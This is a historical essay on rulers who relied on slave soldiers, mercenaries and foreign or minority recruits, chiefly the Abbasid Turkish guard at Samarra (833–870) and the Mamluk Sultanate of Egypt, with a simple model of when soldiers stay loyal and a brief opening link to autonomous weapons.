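# Slave soldiers, mercenaries and foreign recruits: rulers who do not need their subjects to fight

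## Why rulers recruit soldiers with no ties to their subjects

Many rulers have drawn their soldiers from outside the population they governed. In the ninth century the Abbasid caliphs, who ruled from Iraq, built a guard of Turks from Central Asia, many of them slaves. Slave soldiers later governed Egypt in their own name. French kings hired Swiss infantry, Britain recruited its Indian army from a few favoured communities, and several Gulf monarchies enlist foreigners today. These are all examples of an "outsider force", an armed force that a ruler recruits mainly from slaves, foreigners or a distinct minority, so that most of the men have few ties to the governed, the people whom the ruler taxes and commands. This history is relevant today because weapons and robots that can attack people with few human operators could serve the same purpose.

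Rulers recruit outsiders to avoid depending on their subjects to fight for them. Soldiers drawn from the population may refuse to fire on a crowd that could include their cousins, or may join it, just when the ruler most needs them. Paine (2022) argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that an army can betray a dictator without staging a coup, by failing to stop an uprising. In his account, competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so they have little reason to save the dictator. A foreign guard that the public hates can hardly expect to survive the dictator's fall, and this alone may make it fight harder.

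Subjects who serve can also ask for something in return. A ruler who needs thousands of farmers and townsmen to fight has to keep them willing, and they are harder to coerce once they are armed and trained. The Florentine writer Niccolò Machiavelli argued in *The Prince* that it is harder for one citizen to seize control of a republic that fights with its own troops than one that relies on foreign troops. He cited Rome, Sparta and the Swiss as peoples who were both armed and free. These examples do not establish that military service wins rights, but they show what a ruler might fear. A ruler who hires soldiers abroad avoids bargaining with his subjects over service, but still has to bargain with them over money, since their taxes usually fund the soldiers' pay.

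### Four kinds of soldier

Outsider forces differ in how a ruler obtains the men, who pays them, and what they can do if they leave. The last difference matters because soldiers with somewhere else to go can demand more in return for staying.

| Type | How the ruler obtains them | Who pays them | What they can do if they leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slave soldiers | Purchase, capture or levy, usually in youth, then years of training | The patron who owns or has freed them | Very little: they have no kin nearby and no trade but soldiering |
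| Mercenaries | A contract, often with a captain who brings his own men | The employer, often through the captain | Go home, or sell their service to someone else, the enemy included |
| Legionnaires | Foreigners enlist one by one in the state's regular army | The state, on its own payroll | Go home, and often forfeit a pension or a promised right to settle |
| Minority recruits | Men enlist from a favoured community inside the state | The state | Return to their community, whose standing may depend on the ruler |

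Slave soldiers need the most explanation, because arming slaves seems likely to invite revolt. In *Slave Soldiers and Islam* (1981), the historian Daniel Pipes reserves the term "military slavery" for a system that methodically acquires slaves, trains them and employs them as professional soldiers. This excludes household slaves armed in an emergency. The typical recruit was a non-Muslim from beyond the Muslim frontier, old enough to train but still impressionable. He converted to Islam, trained for some five to eight years, and emerged as an adult soldier who might rise to high command. The Arabic word *mamluk* means "one owned", though a patron usually freed his mamluks and kept their allegiance.

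Pipes argues that buying boys had an advantage over hiring men because slaves arrived singly, while mercenaries and tribal allies tended to arrive in bands, with their own leaders and old loyalties. The buyer could choose each slave, and a boy alone in a strange country had nobody to attach himself to except his master and his fellow recruits. But a ruler had to buy the boys years before he needed them to fight, enemies could cut the routes by which they came, and the expense weighed most on a dynasty already in decline.

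History Today's *Masters and Mamluks* opens with a scene that shows the loyalty rulers were paying for. A commander whose line has broken tells his men to save themselves. They refuse, reminding him that he freed them from slavery and made them rich, then hamstring their own horses and attack on foot. The scene reads like a set piece, and chroniclers had reasons to polish such stories, but the men's argument is simply that they owe him everything they have.

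Minority recruits are unusual because they are subjects themselves. They are outsiders because their community is separate from the majority and has a stake in the regime that the majority lacks. Saddam Hussein, for example, drew heavily on his own Sunni Arab minority for the Iraqi security apparatus. The categories also overlap, as with the Janissaries, whom the Ottoman sultans took as Christian boys from their own provinces and made into outsiders through their upbringing.

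### The guardianship dilemma and a condition for loyalty

Cutting the soldiers' ties to the governed deals with only one of a ruler's two problems, because an army strong enough to protect him is also strong enough to remove him. If he keeps the army weak to reduce that risk, he remains exposed to his other enemies. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. Coups accounted for more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002, according to figures from the political scientist Milan Svolik cited in McMahon and Slantchev's *The Guardianship Dilemma* (2015).

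A foreign army is no weaker than a native one, so recruiting outsiders cannot remove the dilemma. It can only change the soldiers' reasons for obeying. A simple condition makes those reasons easier to see. Suppose that soldiers stay loyal while

w ≥ pV − (1 − p)L

where w is the value to them of continued service, p the chance that a revolt succeeds, V the prize if it does, and L the loss if it fails. The right-hand side is what they can expect from revolt: the prize multiplied by the chance of winning it, less the loss multiplied by the chance of suffering it. This is an illustration, and nobody has measured these quantities for a caliph's guard.

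Let w be 10, V be 40 and L be 20. If a revolt has a 30 per cent chance of success, it is worth 12 − 14 = −2, and the soldiers stay. At 60 per cent it is worth 24 − 8 = 16, more than the 10 they get from serving, so they revolt. At 40 per cent it is worth 16 − 12 = 4, so they stay while they are paid but revolt if the treasury runs out of money and w falls to 0. In general, revolt becomes the better choice once p exceeds (w + L)/(V + L), which here is one half while the soldiers are paid and one third when they are not.

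The condition also gives a simple reason to recruit soldiers with no ties to the governed. Suppose an order to fire on a crowd reduces the value of a local soldier's service by 8, because of his grief or his neighbours' hatred, but does not affect a foreigner. The local soldier's service is now worth 2 to him. At a 40 per cent chance of success, he turns against the ruler and the foreigner stays, though both draw the same wage.

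Rulers have also tried to change the other terms. A slave soldier who cannot go home has more to lose from failure, which raises L. Keeping troops apart from the population denies them civilian allies, which should lower p. Many Muslim armies organised their units by ethnic origin. In the theory Bacharach describes, rivalry would make the units compete on the battlefield, and mutual jealousy would keep them in balance.

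Each of these measures can also work against the ruler. The historian Carl Petry writes in *The Mamluk Sultanate* that isolation taught slave soldiers to despise civilians and also to fear them, because the soldiers were outnumbered by a hostile population. They came to see themselves as a privileged caste entitled to an outsized share of the state's revenue. Petry finds that few regimes managed to confine such soldiers to military work, and that some rulers ended up as figureheads for their own slaves. Men who have trained together since boyhood can also act together, which raises p again.

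The condition treats a whole force as a single decision-maker, when in practice each soldier has to guess what the others will do. It also ignores desertion and foreign enemies. McMahon and Slantchev show with a formal model that a grave foreign threat can keep an army loyal, because plotters who seize the state must then defend it themselves.

### Machiavelli against hired arms, Ibn Khaldun for slave soldiers

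Machiavelli had watched foreign armies overrun an Italy that had long relied on mercenaries, and he blamed the mercenaries, whom he called "useless and dangerous". He argued that they fight only for a small wage, which is not enough to make them die for their employer. A poor captain will lose the war, and an able one will pursue his own greatness at his employer's expense. Machiavelli's best example is Francesco Sforza, whom Milan hired against Venice. Sforza beat the Venetians at Caravaggio in 1448 and then allied with them against Milan. Venice, for its part, killed its own captain Carmagnola because it doubted that he would win any more battles for it but dared not let him go.

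*The Prince* rates auxiliaries, troops borrowed from another ruler, as even worse than mercenaries. Mercenaries need time to organise against the man who pays them, but auxiliaries arrive united and already obey somebody else, so that "losing, one is undone, and winning, one is their captive". A Byzantine emperor brought ten thousand Turks into Greece to fight his neighbours, and they would not leave when the war ended.

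Machiavelli's argument against mercenaries has a weakness that he half admits. Florence and Venice gained territory with hired captains who never made themselves princes, and he attributes Florence's safety to luck. He claims that because John Hawkwood, the English captain who served Florence, did not conquer, nobody can know whether he was loyal. By that reasoning, no record of good service could count against the argument, because any faithful mercenary could be dismissed as untested or as a piece of luck. Machiavelli's case is stronger on incentives, since an employer who depends on one captain gives him both the means to revolt and something to gain by it.

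It is less clear that any of this applies to slave soldiers, because Machiavelli defines a prince's own forces as those made up of subjects, citizens or dependents, and a mamluk who grew up in his patron's barracks could well count as a dependent.

The North African historian Ibn Khaldun, who reached Egypt in 1382, thought the mamluks had saved Islam. In a passage that Petry quotes, he describes an Abbasid state so sunk in luxury that its people would not rally to defend it, and the Mongols destroyed it. He says God then sent the Muslims rulers and loyal helpers from among the Turks, through a slavery that "hides in itself a divine blessing". Merchants brought the slaves to Egypt in batches, and government buyers bid more than the slaves were worth in order to strengthen their loyalty. The recruits studied the Qur'an in barracks, then learned archery, fencing and horsemanship. Masters who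 judged their recruits ready to fight and die doubled their pay and enlarged their grants. Ibn Khaldun thought the new intakes that followed kept the state vigorous.

Petry does not consider this flattery, because Ibn Khaldun came to admire the regime years before it sheltered him. But Ibn Khaldun kept revising the book in Cairo while he held offices under its sultans.

Machiavelli and Ibn Khaldun both observed that comfortable people lose the habit of fighting. Machiavelli says this of the Italian priests and townsmen who began enlisting foreigners. He wanted to arm the citizens again, while Ibn Khaldun wanted to keep importing men who were not yet used to comfort. They also judge success from different points of view. Ibn Khaldun mentions with approval that some mamluks rose to the sultan's throne. Their rise may have rescued the community of believers, but for the family that bought them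 it was the guardianship dilemma at its worst. Poets disagreed about whether a master should rely on slaves. One held that "One obedient slave is better than three hundred sons", because sons wish for their father's death and the slave for his master's glory. Al-Mutanabbi thought no one was more stupid than a man who makes his slave his master.

### Why Muslim-ruled states relied on slave soldiers

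Slaves have fought in many countries, but nowhere did they matter as much for as long as in the Muslim world. Pipes finds slave soldiers in nearly every Muslim dynasty between Spain and Bengal before modern times, although Islamic law never called for them. He argues that Islam set ideals for public life that no government could meet. Muslims who saw their rulers fall short withdrew from the army, and the rulers had to look for soldiers elsewhere. He thinks withdrawal was easier because people gave their loyalty to their family or to the whole community of believers, with little left for a territorial ruler, and saw little reason to join a war between Muslim princes. His standard example is Egypt, whose governments relied on soldiers from outside the country from the Arab conquest of 642 until the nineteenth century. Slavery gave rulers a way to find such men and bind them to their service.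 New dynasties seldom began with slave soldiers, but turned to them two or three generations later, when their original troops had become unreliable.

Patricia Crone emphasized legitimacy in *Slaves on Horses* (1980). She argued that the Arab conquests had destroyed the older cultures that might have given a dynasty a right to rule, and Islam did not supply a new one, so rulers relied on force instead.

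Other historians accept the scale of military slavery among Muslims but doubt that Islam explains it. Reuven Amitai (2009), in *Military Slavery in the Islamic World*, agrees that no other culture gave armed slaves such importance over so wide an area, but he finds nothing particularly Islamic about the institution except that it took root among Muslims. Pipes concedes that religion and law did not require it, so the two disagree only about whether a wider "Islamic civilisation" explains it. The claim that no other society had such a system is also open to question. *Arming Slaves* (2006), the collection in which Amitai published *The Mamlūk Institution*, has a chapter on military slavery among the Chikunda of southern Africa between 1750 and 1900. Pipes can reply that his definition is narrower, as he did in Middle East Forum's *Military Slaves* (2000), where he granted that slaves fought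 in many places but held that Muslims used them in a unique way. But the more narrowly he defines the system, the weaker its uniqueness becomes as evidence for his explanation.

Historians also disagree about how the system began. In *Samarcande et Samarra*, Étienne de la Vaissière found no text showing that the caliph al-Mu'tasim (833–842) bought boys, and no trace of training barracks in his capital. He thinks that the caliphs first gathered skilled warriors led by their own nobles, and that the full mamluk system came only towards 900, after that arrangement had ended in the murder of several caliphs. The historian Abbès Zouache, who reviewed the book in 2012, accepts the later date but finds some of the demographic evidence unconvincing. Other specialists reply that the sources do not show that the recruits were grown men either. If de la Vaissière is right, rulers adopted the system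 because freer soldiers had killed their predecessors, and the attitudes of ordinary Muslims had little to do with it.

Pipes's picture of a passive population also has exceptions, such as the civilians of Baghdad who took up arms in the civil war of 865. Petry explains the caliphs' choice more simply. The earlier Umayyad dynasty had relied on garrisons of Arab tribesmen. By the ninth century the descendants of those men had largely merged with the people around them, and the Abbasids had no favoured group to call on. They therefore turned to men without local ties, whose position would depend on the ruler who acquired them. Petry's account does not explain why the practice lasted a thousand years, as Pipes tries to do. But it does not depend on a theory of Islam, and any ruler who had lost his natural supporters could have reasoned the same way.

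## The Abbasid caliphs and their Turkish guard, 833–870

The caliph al-Mu'tasim (833–842) came to the throne after a civil war had discredited the dynasty's old army. When his father, Harun al-Rashid, died in 809, two of al-Mu'tasim's brothers fought over the succession. Al-Ma'mun won, but many of the Abbasids' own troops had opposed him. The old army included the *abna*, descendants of the soldiers from Khurasan, in eastern Iran, who had brought the Abbasids to power and then settled in Iraq. The *abna* had homes and patrons in Baghdad, the capital, and a stake in who ruled there.

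Hugh Kennedy (2004), in *The Decline and Fall of the First Muslim Empire*, finds no direct statement of why the caliphs then recruited a new kind of army, but infers that they wanted a more reliable force than the one whose rivalries had led to the war. Al-Mu'tasim had begun collecting Turks while still a prince, and Middle East Forum says 4,000 of them went on an expedition to Egypt in 828. As caliph he added more, along with Slavs and Berbers. The Ashmolean Museum's *Abbasid Ceramics* repeats a report that his army reached nearly 70,000, which may well be an exaggeration.

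The Turks were good soldiers. The essayist al-Jahiz compared five groups in the caliph's army and ranked the Turks far above the others in fighting, riding and discipline, according to *The Turks* (2018). He was writing for a courtier of Turkish descent, but the army's campaigns partly support his judgement. Kennedy credits the new army with restoring order in Egypt, fighting the Byzantines on equal terms and subduing Armenia more thoroughly than any earlier caliph had.

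### Whether the Turks were slaves

Matthew Gordon argues in *The Breaking of a Thousand Swords* (2001) that the caliphs' Turkish soldiers were slaves and that the mamluk tradition began with them. He distinguishes the "Baghdadi" Turks, who had lived in the city for years, absorbed its customs and supplied the leaders, from the "steppe" Turks, who were recent captives or purchases and knew little of Islam. Kent Schull, reviewing the book in 2004, objects that the sources never call the men mamluks but use a word for clients, which he takes to imply free Muslims. He adds that the soldiers drew salaries and held high office.

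Neither objection is decisive, because a client could be a freed slave, and later mamluks also drew salaries and held high office. Some careers support Gordon. Wasif, later one of the most powerful commanders, had worked as a slave armourer in a Baghdad household before al-Mu'tasim bought him. Bugha the Elder also entered service as a slave, but he brought a son with him, so he was too old for the caliph to raise in a barracks. De la Vaissière doubts that the caliphs bought boys at all. He accepts that the Turks passed through slavery, but considers it a brief stage by which foreign warriors entered Muslim society.

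Kennedy's explanation of what followed holds whether the men were slaves or free. They belonged to no local tribe, owned no inherited land in the old provinces and had no income except what the state paid them, so they could not tolerate a government that tried to dismiss them or ran out of money.

### The move to Samarra

The new troops and the people of Baghdad soon clashed. The ninth-century geographer al-Ya'qubi describes Turks who galloped through the streets and knocked people down, and townsmen who killed some of them in return. In 836 the caliph al-Mu'tasim moved his court and army up the Tigris to a new city, Samarra. Novák (1995), in *Die „Samarra'-Zeit" als Wendepunkt der islamischen Geschichte*, gives the growing violence as the reason for the move.

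At Samarra, al-Mu'tasim could separate the soldiers from his other subjects. Al-Ya'qubi writes that the caliph gave the Turks their own quarters, with mosques, baths and shops, away from the rest of the population. He bought slave women as wives for them and forbade them to marry local people. The wives received fixed stipends and were listed in the registers, and no soldier could divorce or leave his wife. Al-Mu'tasim apparently wanted to raise a second generation of soldiers who, like their fathers, had no relatives among his other subjects.

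Kennedy shows in *Military Pay and the Economy of the Early Islamic State* that early Islamic armies generally drew salaries rather than grants of land, and the Turkish guard was likewise paid in cash. At Samarra the leading Turks also acquired estates and government posts, so they had more than their wages to defend.

Under the early Abbasids, notable families from cities such as Basra and Kufa had served as governors and commanders, so people in the provinces often had a patron or a relative near the centre of power. Kennedy argues that the new army ended these ties, and that the dynasty had no popular support when it later got into trouble. He may overstate the point, since the civilians of Baghdad did fight for a caliph in 865, although the soldiers had started that conflict and the civilians' caliph lost.

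### Murder and succession, 861–870

For about 25 years after the move, the guard killed no caliph, and the government seems to have met its payroll. Al-Mutawakkil (847–861), a son of al-Mu'tasim, then tried to reduce the commanders' power. In 849 he ordered the arrest of Itakh, one of the greatest of them, who died in prison. He also built up other troops. In 861 he ordered the confiscation of Wasif's estates in western Iran, intending to give them to his favourite, al-Fath ibn Khaqan. By then he had quarrelled with his eldest son and heir, al-Muntasir, so the commanders had a possible successor who might welcome his father's removal.

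In December 861 Turkish officers murdered al-Mutawakkil in his palace. *The History of al-Tabari Vol. 34* describes the killing. Al-Tabari was writing about his own lifetime, often from first-hand reports, and most of what is known about the next nine years comes from him. Al-Mutawakkil had sharply lowered w, the value of continued service in the loyalty condition set out earlier, for the commanders of his guard, because they now had reason to fear for their property and perhaps their lives if they stayed loyal.

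| Caliph | Reign | Family | End of the reign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Muntasir | 861–862 | Son of al-Mutawakkil | Died after six months, perhaps of poison |
| Al-Musta'in | 862–866 | Grandson of al-Mu'tasim | Abdicated after a civil war; his successor had him killed |
| Al-Mu'tazz | 866–869 | Son of al-Mutawakkil | Soldiers deposed him, and he died in their custody |
| Al-Muhtadi | 869–870 | Grandson of al-Mu'tasim | Soldiers killed him |

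The commanders' first concern was to avoid revenge for killing al-Mutawakkil. They made al-Muntasir remove his two brothers from the succession, and when he died they had to find a caliph who would not punish them. Al-Tabari's next volume, *The Crisis of the 'Abbasid Caliphate* (translated in 1985), describes how they chose one. The leaders of the Turks and of two other corps swore to accept whomever Bugha the Elder, Bugha the Younger, and Utamish chose. They ruled out every son of al-Mutawakkil but insisted that the throne stay with the descendants of al-Mu'tasim, whom they called their patron. They settled on his grandson al-Musta'in.

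Bugha the Elder had doubts about this choice. In a version that al-Tabari's modern editors add from another writer, he wanted a caliph whom the soldiers would fear and respect. He warned that if they picked a man who feared them, they would compete among themselves and kill one another. The speech is suspect because it was reportedly made at a secret meeting and closely matches what happened later. But the story goes back to Bugha's secretary, who had administered the oaths.

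The choice of al-Musta'in was unpopular in Samarra. When the commanders presented him at the palace, about fifty horsemen arrived shouting for al-Mu'tazz, one of the sons the commanders had passed over, and roughly a thousand people from the markets joined them. The crowd looted the palace armoury, where bath attendants and sellers of barley juice took shields and spears. Some rioters killed Turks in the streets. The new government then paid only soldiers who swore allegiance.

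In 863 soldiers mutinied over their wages, and the Turks of Samarra rioted against the caliph's financial agents and extracted more money than the treasury could afford. They killed Utamish, who had become vizier, or chief minister, although he was a Turkish commander himself. Two years later, after another feud among the officers, Wasif and Bugha the Younger fled to Baghdad with the caliph, al-Musta'in. The Turks who had stayed in Samarra took al-Mu'tazz out of prison, made him caliph and besieged Baghdad until al-Musta'in gave up.

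The soldiers had now enthroned al-Mu'tazz, a son of al-Mutawakkil. The commanders had tried to keep al-Mutawakkil's sons off the throne in 862, and their fears proved sound. Al-Mu'tazz resented Bugha the Younger, who had led the plot against his father, and had him executed in 868. Kennedy recounts that discontented troops had already killed Wasif in October 867, after he told them to "eat dirt" because he had nothing else to give them.

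In July 869 the soldiers demanded 50,000 dinars from al-Mu'tazz, who could not find the money. His mother was very rich but refused to help. The soldiers deposed him, and he died within days.

His successor, al-Muhtadi, lived austerely, heard petitions in person and won some popular support. During his short reign the rank and file turned against their officers. They complained that the commanders' estates were draining the treasury, and asked to be paid every two months and commanded by one of the caliph's brothers. Al-Muhtadi tried to use these divisions to recover his authority. Musa ibn Bugha, a general and son of Bugha the Elder, marched on the capital after the caliph promised one of Musa's brothers a pardon and then had him executed. Al-Muhtadi appealed to the people, but too few could help him against trained cavalry. Soldiers killed him in June 870.

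### Why no soldier took the throne

The soldiers made and removed caliphs for nine years, yet none of them claimed the title. Muslims expected a caliph to come from the Prophet's tribe, so the soldiers had no hereditary right to the office, while the Abbasids belonged to the Prophet's wider family. A Turkish commander who claimed it would have had to persuade governors and scholars across the empire to accept him. A compliant Abbasid could confirm the commanders' posts and order their pay without having to win that acceptance. Even military strongmen who defied the caliphs in the following century wanted a robe and a banner from them as proof of appointment.

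The commanders were also rivals. Each could accept an Abbasid more easily than one of the others, and a man who seized the throne would have become the next target. They could still hand down real power in their families, as when Wasif's command passed to his son Salih and Bugha the Elder's to his son Musa. A poem that al-Tabari's translator quotes describes "a caliph in a cage, between Wasif and Bugha", who repeats what they tell him, like a parrot. In Egypt, slave soldiers did take the throne in 1250.

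### An army that cost more than the land tax

Al-Tabari reports that the army's annual pay in the 860s was twice the land tax receipts of the whole realm. This figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kennedy reads it as military salaries while the translator's foreword describes it as the total cost of government, and land tax was only part of the state's income. More importantly, Kennedy cautions that many provinces had effectively stopped paying by this time. If an army had once cost as much as the entire land tax, it would cost twice the receipts after half of them stopped arriving, even if soldiers' pay stayed the same.

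The caliphs were certainly short of money. Soldiers expected a bonus when a new caliph took office, and in 866 al-Mu'tazz had to cut it from ten months' pay to two. He later lost his throne over the 50,000 dinars his soldiers demanded, a small sum by older standards. A revenue list said to date from the reign of his great-grandfather Harun al-Rashid records about 164 million dirhams a year from southern Iraq alone. At the list's rate of 22 dirhams to the dinar, the soldiers' demand came to 1.1 million dirhams, less than 1 per cent of that revenue.

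Kennedy puts much of the blame on the lack of credit. Later European kings could borrow when taxes fell short, but no lender could finance a caliph on the scale he needed. Nor could he cut the soldiers' pay or dismiss some of them, because they had nothing else to live on and would fight. He could only extort money from officials, sometimes by torture, which usually raised less than he had hoped. A brief shortage could therefore become a fight for the throne. Soldiers with farms or families nearby might have been able to wait a few months for their pay.

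### How the crisis ended, and what it cost

The killings stopped under al-Mu'tamid (870–892), another son of al-Mutawakkil. His brother al-Muwaffaq took charge of the army and worked closely with Musa ibn Bugha, so the troops had an Abbasid commander, as the mutineers had asked. The government also reduced the size of the army and balanced its budget. A common enemy, the Zanj, may have helped. These enslaved labourers in southern Iraq had begun a revolt in 869 that lasted until the early 880s and threatened the province that paid the soldiers' wages.

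By then the caliphs had lost much of their empire. Ahmad ibn Tulun, the son of a Turkish slave soldier, became governor of Egypt in 868, made himself independent with his own slave army and later took much of Syria. The caliphs had also lost most of the Iranian plateau. In Harun al-Rashid's revenue list, Egypt, Syria, Khurasan, and the districts of Rayy and Isfahan together yielded about 128 million dirhams a year, compared with 164 million from southern Iraq. Such lists are rough guides, and Campopiano (2012) began a study of the period by correcting the tax figures earlier historians used.

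The guard did not cause all these losses. Spain and North Africa had broken away before al-Mu'tasim became caliph, and Khurasan already had its own line of governors. Kennedy also emphasises conversion to Islam, which produced local Muslim leaders who no longer needed the caliph to justify their rule. But nine years of fighting at the centre left nobody able to stop the provinces from breaking away. Once they had gone, the soldiers depended even more on the farmland of Iraq, where neglected canals and war were reducing the harvests. Two later caliphs ran modest surpluses, but under al-Muqtadir (908–932) army pay exceeded revenue again, and in 935 a general took over what remained of the caliphs' political power.

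## The Mamluk Sultanate of Egypt and Syria, 1250–1517

Unlike the Turkish commanders at Samarra, the mamluks of Egypt took the throne themselves. They killed their sultan in May 1250 and replaced him with one of their own officers within months. For most of the next 267 years, men who had arrived as foreign slaves governed Egypt and Syria, and the ruler usually came from the same corps that guarded him. The mamluks killed or deposed many of their sultans, but no popular uprising overthrew them.

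### From the slave market to a land grant

Most recruits in the thirteenth century were Kipchak Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea, but by the end of the fourteenth most were Circassians from the Caucasus. The sultan bought the largest number, and his commanders, the amirs, bought others for their own households. A boy who belonged to the sultan usually went to a barracks in the citadel that Saladin had begun above Cairo. There he converted to Islam and received the schooling in religion and arms that Ibn Khaldun admired. The sultan then freed him, often along with the rest of his intake, and gave him a horse, weapons and a place on the payroll.

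The freed soldier owed loyalty to his patron and also to the comrades he had trained with, the nearest thing he had to brothers. They could expect offices if their patron became sultan, and dismissal or worse if a rival did.

The ablest men rose to be amirs of ten, forty or a hundred, according to how many horsemen each had to maintain. An amir lived mainly off an *iqta*, a grant of the tax revenue from particular land in return for service. Lisa Blaydes's *Land, Property Rights and Institutional Durability in Medieval Egypt* (2018) describes how these grants worked. A commander might hold between one and ten villages, keeping about a third of the revenue and passing the rest to his soldiers. He lived in Cairo, far from his villages, and left agents to manage them. The regime moved holders from place to place so that none built up a local following. The sultan could also ruin an amir by giving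 his villages to someone else, without the siege that a European king might need to dispossess a baron.

### The coup of 1250

The Mamluk regime began with the bodyguard of al-Salih Ayyub, the last strong sultan of Saladin's dynasty, the Ayyubids, who came to power in Cairo in 1240. His relatives in Syria were quarrelling with him and with one another, and the ethnic groups in his own army were at odds. Petry writes that he therefore imported at least 1,000 Kipchak mamluks as a personal guard. He housed some of them in a garrison on the Nile. People called the river *bahr*, "the sea", so the men became known as the Bahriyya.

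In 1249 Louis IX of France landed in the Nile Delta with a crusading army and took the port of Damietta. Al-Salih died during the campaign, but his mamluks defeated the French, captured Louis and held him for ransom. The new sultan, al-Salih's son Turanshah, arrived from his base in upper Mesopotamia with his own followers and made clear that he intended to give them the senior mamluks' positions. The senior mamluks murdered him on 2 May 1250. Like al-Mutawakkil in 861, he had threatened commanders who still controlled the troops. Turanshah was more vulnerable, because these men had just destroyed an invading army and no other force in Egypt could protect him from them.

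The officers first considered inviting an Ayyubid prince from Syria to rule, then chose al-Salih's widow, Shajar al-Durr, a former slave who had given the Bahriyya valuable land grants. Rival units insisted on a member of the dynasty. As a compromise, a senior mamluk officer, Aybak, became sultan but had to share the title with a young Ayyubid prince. Aybak also married Shajar al-Durr. In 1257 assassins killed Aybak, supposedly on her orders because he planned to marry a princess from Mosul. She died violently within days.

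These arrangements resemble the Turkish commanders' search for a pliable Abbasid, but a sultan, unlike a caliph, needed no particular ancestry, so a soldier could claim the office if he could hold it. The Mongols sacked Baghdad and killed the caliph in 1258, and two years later they occupied Aleppo and Damascus. The mamluk Qutuz deposed Aybak's young son, arguing that a boy could not meet such a threat. In September 1260 he defeated the Mongols at Ayn Jalut in Palestine. Their commander, Hulegu, had already withdrawn much of his army, but the victory let the mamluks justify their rule by presenting themselves as the defenders of Islam.

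Baybars, one of Qutuz's officers, had expected the governorship of Aleppo and did not get it. He and other disappointed amirs killed Qutuz on the way back to Egypt. Petry notes that the other conspirators swore loyalty to Baybars only after he had recognised their privileges as his peers. In 1261 Baybars installed a survivor of the Abbasid family as caliph in Cairo, and this caliph formally granted him the right to rule.

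### How the regime kept its subjects out of arms

Saladin's heirs had bought foreign soldiers to protect their dynasty, and the mamluks went on buying them as their own successors. A mamluk's son grew up free and Muslim, spoke Arabic, and had friends and often in-laws in the city, so he was the kind of local man the system existed to exclude. Blaydes, following the historian Ulrich Haarmann, describes a "basic law" of the sultanate under which only mamluks could hold military and political authority and their sons did not count as mamluks, so each generation of the elite had to come from abroad.

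The soldiers' control of farmland also deprived the population of leaders who might have raised an army. By the late Middle Ages the state controlled most of Egypt's arable land and paid its soldiers with the revenue. Wickham, in *The power of property*, uses surviving Arabic documents to show that private landowning was normal in Egypt until late in the eleventh century and beyond. This began to change after about 1100, well before the mamluks took power, so they inherited a country with few independent landowners and had good reason to keep it that way. An entry in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics* claims more broadly that rulers' reliance on slave armies discouraged a hereditary baronage from forming in Muslim societies. In Egypt, the decline of private landowning and the reliance on slave soldiers probably reinforced each other.

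The Mamluks never excluded locals completely. Qutuz's army at Ayn Jalut included Egyptian conscripts as well as Ayyubid cavalry. Many sons of mamluks joined the *halqa*, an auxiliary corps of freeborn troops, where they waited a long time for grants worth less than a mamluk's. Sultan Hasan, who reigned twice between 1347 and 1361, promoted mamluks' sons to high command, partly because he distrusted the mamluks. One of his own mamluks, Yalbugha, overthrew and killed him.

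The Bedouin were the largest group of armed subjects, and the sultans treated them more harshly in Egypt than in Syria. In Upper Egypt the army put down tribal revolts, impaled or flayed prisoners, and sold their families into slavery. Some sultans also took hostages from the tribes and confiscated their weapons. In Syria the tribes patrolled the roads and fought as auxiliaries against the Mongols, and the sultans tried to win over rebels with gifts and pardons. This contrast fits the idea that subjects gain bargaining power when a ruler needs them to fight. It is not a clean test, because the Syrian tribes also had leverage from being able to defect to an enemy across the border.

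Townspeople had less bargaining power. Blaydes, drawing on other historians, writes that they depended on mamluk patrons and seldom managed to act together. Crowds sometimes attacked amirs' grain warehouses, and a riot could lead to negotiations over prices or an unpopular official, but rioters could not decide who governed. The soldiers also rioted, and they were more dangerous. In 1434 mamluks whose pay was late looted the houses of amirs and officials, and then shops and markets.

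Religious scholars had more durable influence. The sultans needed them to staff the courts and to endorse a government of former slaves as lawful. *The New Palgrave* entry names religious leaders, not landowners, as the main source of resistance to rulers in Muslim societies. The scholars' moral authority did not always protect them. In the 1450s mamluk soldiers in Cairo seized the horses of judges and scholars, who then had to ride donkeys and mules.

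### Why a sultan's son rarely kept the throne

A mamluk's loyalty to his patron did not pass to the patron's heir. A new sultan who left his father's mamluks in place therefore depended on soldiers who owed him nothing personally. If he bought and promoted his own mamluks instead, he gave his father's men the motive that had led to Turanshah's murder.

Baybars's son Berke Khan tried the second course after his father died in 1277. The senior amirs besieged him in the citadel and made him abdicate. They replaced him with a younger brother for a few months while Qalawun, an old comrade of Baybars, prepared to take the throne. Qalawun's son Khalil had his father's viceroy killed and several other amirs strangled. In 1293 a group of commanders caught Khalil away from his escort on a hunt and cut him to pieces. Another heir, Faraj, reportedly had more than 2,000 of his father's Circassian mamluks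 put to death in the early fifteenth century. He was deposed and murdered in 1412.

In the fifteenth century it became almost routine for a sultan who had risen from the ranks of the slave soldiers to name his son as heir, and for the army to replace the son with another former slave soon after the sultan died. The sons of Barsbay, Jaqmaq and Inal each lost the throne to the commander-in-chief within a few months of inheriting it, in 1438, 1453 and 1461.

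Writers often count about 47 sultans over the 267 years from 1250 to 1517, an average of 5.7 years each. Humphreys (2005), in *The Politics of the Mamluk Sultanate*, counts 61 men and one woman. He starts in 1238, but that accounts for only three of the extra rulers, all Ayyubids. Some of the others may come from counting a man again when he returned to the throne, as several did. If there were 62 sultans in the same 267 years, the average would be about 4.3 years.

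Neither average describes a typical reign. Al-Nasir Muhammad, another son of Qalawun, ruled three times for a total of about 42 years, and Qaytbay ruled for 28. Together they ruled for more than a quarter of the period, while many other sultans ruled for less than a year. These averages matter because scholars have compared rulers' tenures in Europe and the Islamic world, but a short reign meant something different in Cairo than under a hereditary monarchy. The murder of a sultan changed who held the highest office and which household got the best posts, but the corps kept the land and the weapons.

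Qalawun's family is the main exception to the rule against sons succeeding their fathers. His descendants held the throne from 1290 to 1382, apart from three interruptions between 1294 and 1310. Humphreys describes the years after al-Nasir Muhammad's death in 1341 as practically a "puppet sultanate", in which only two sultans lasted long and neither controlled the political system. Amirs who could not agree on one of their own could accept a child of the old family. In 1382 Barquq, a Circassian who had been one of Yalbugha's mamluks, deposed the last of the line.

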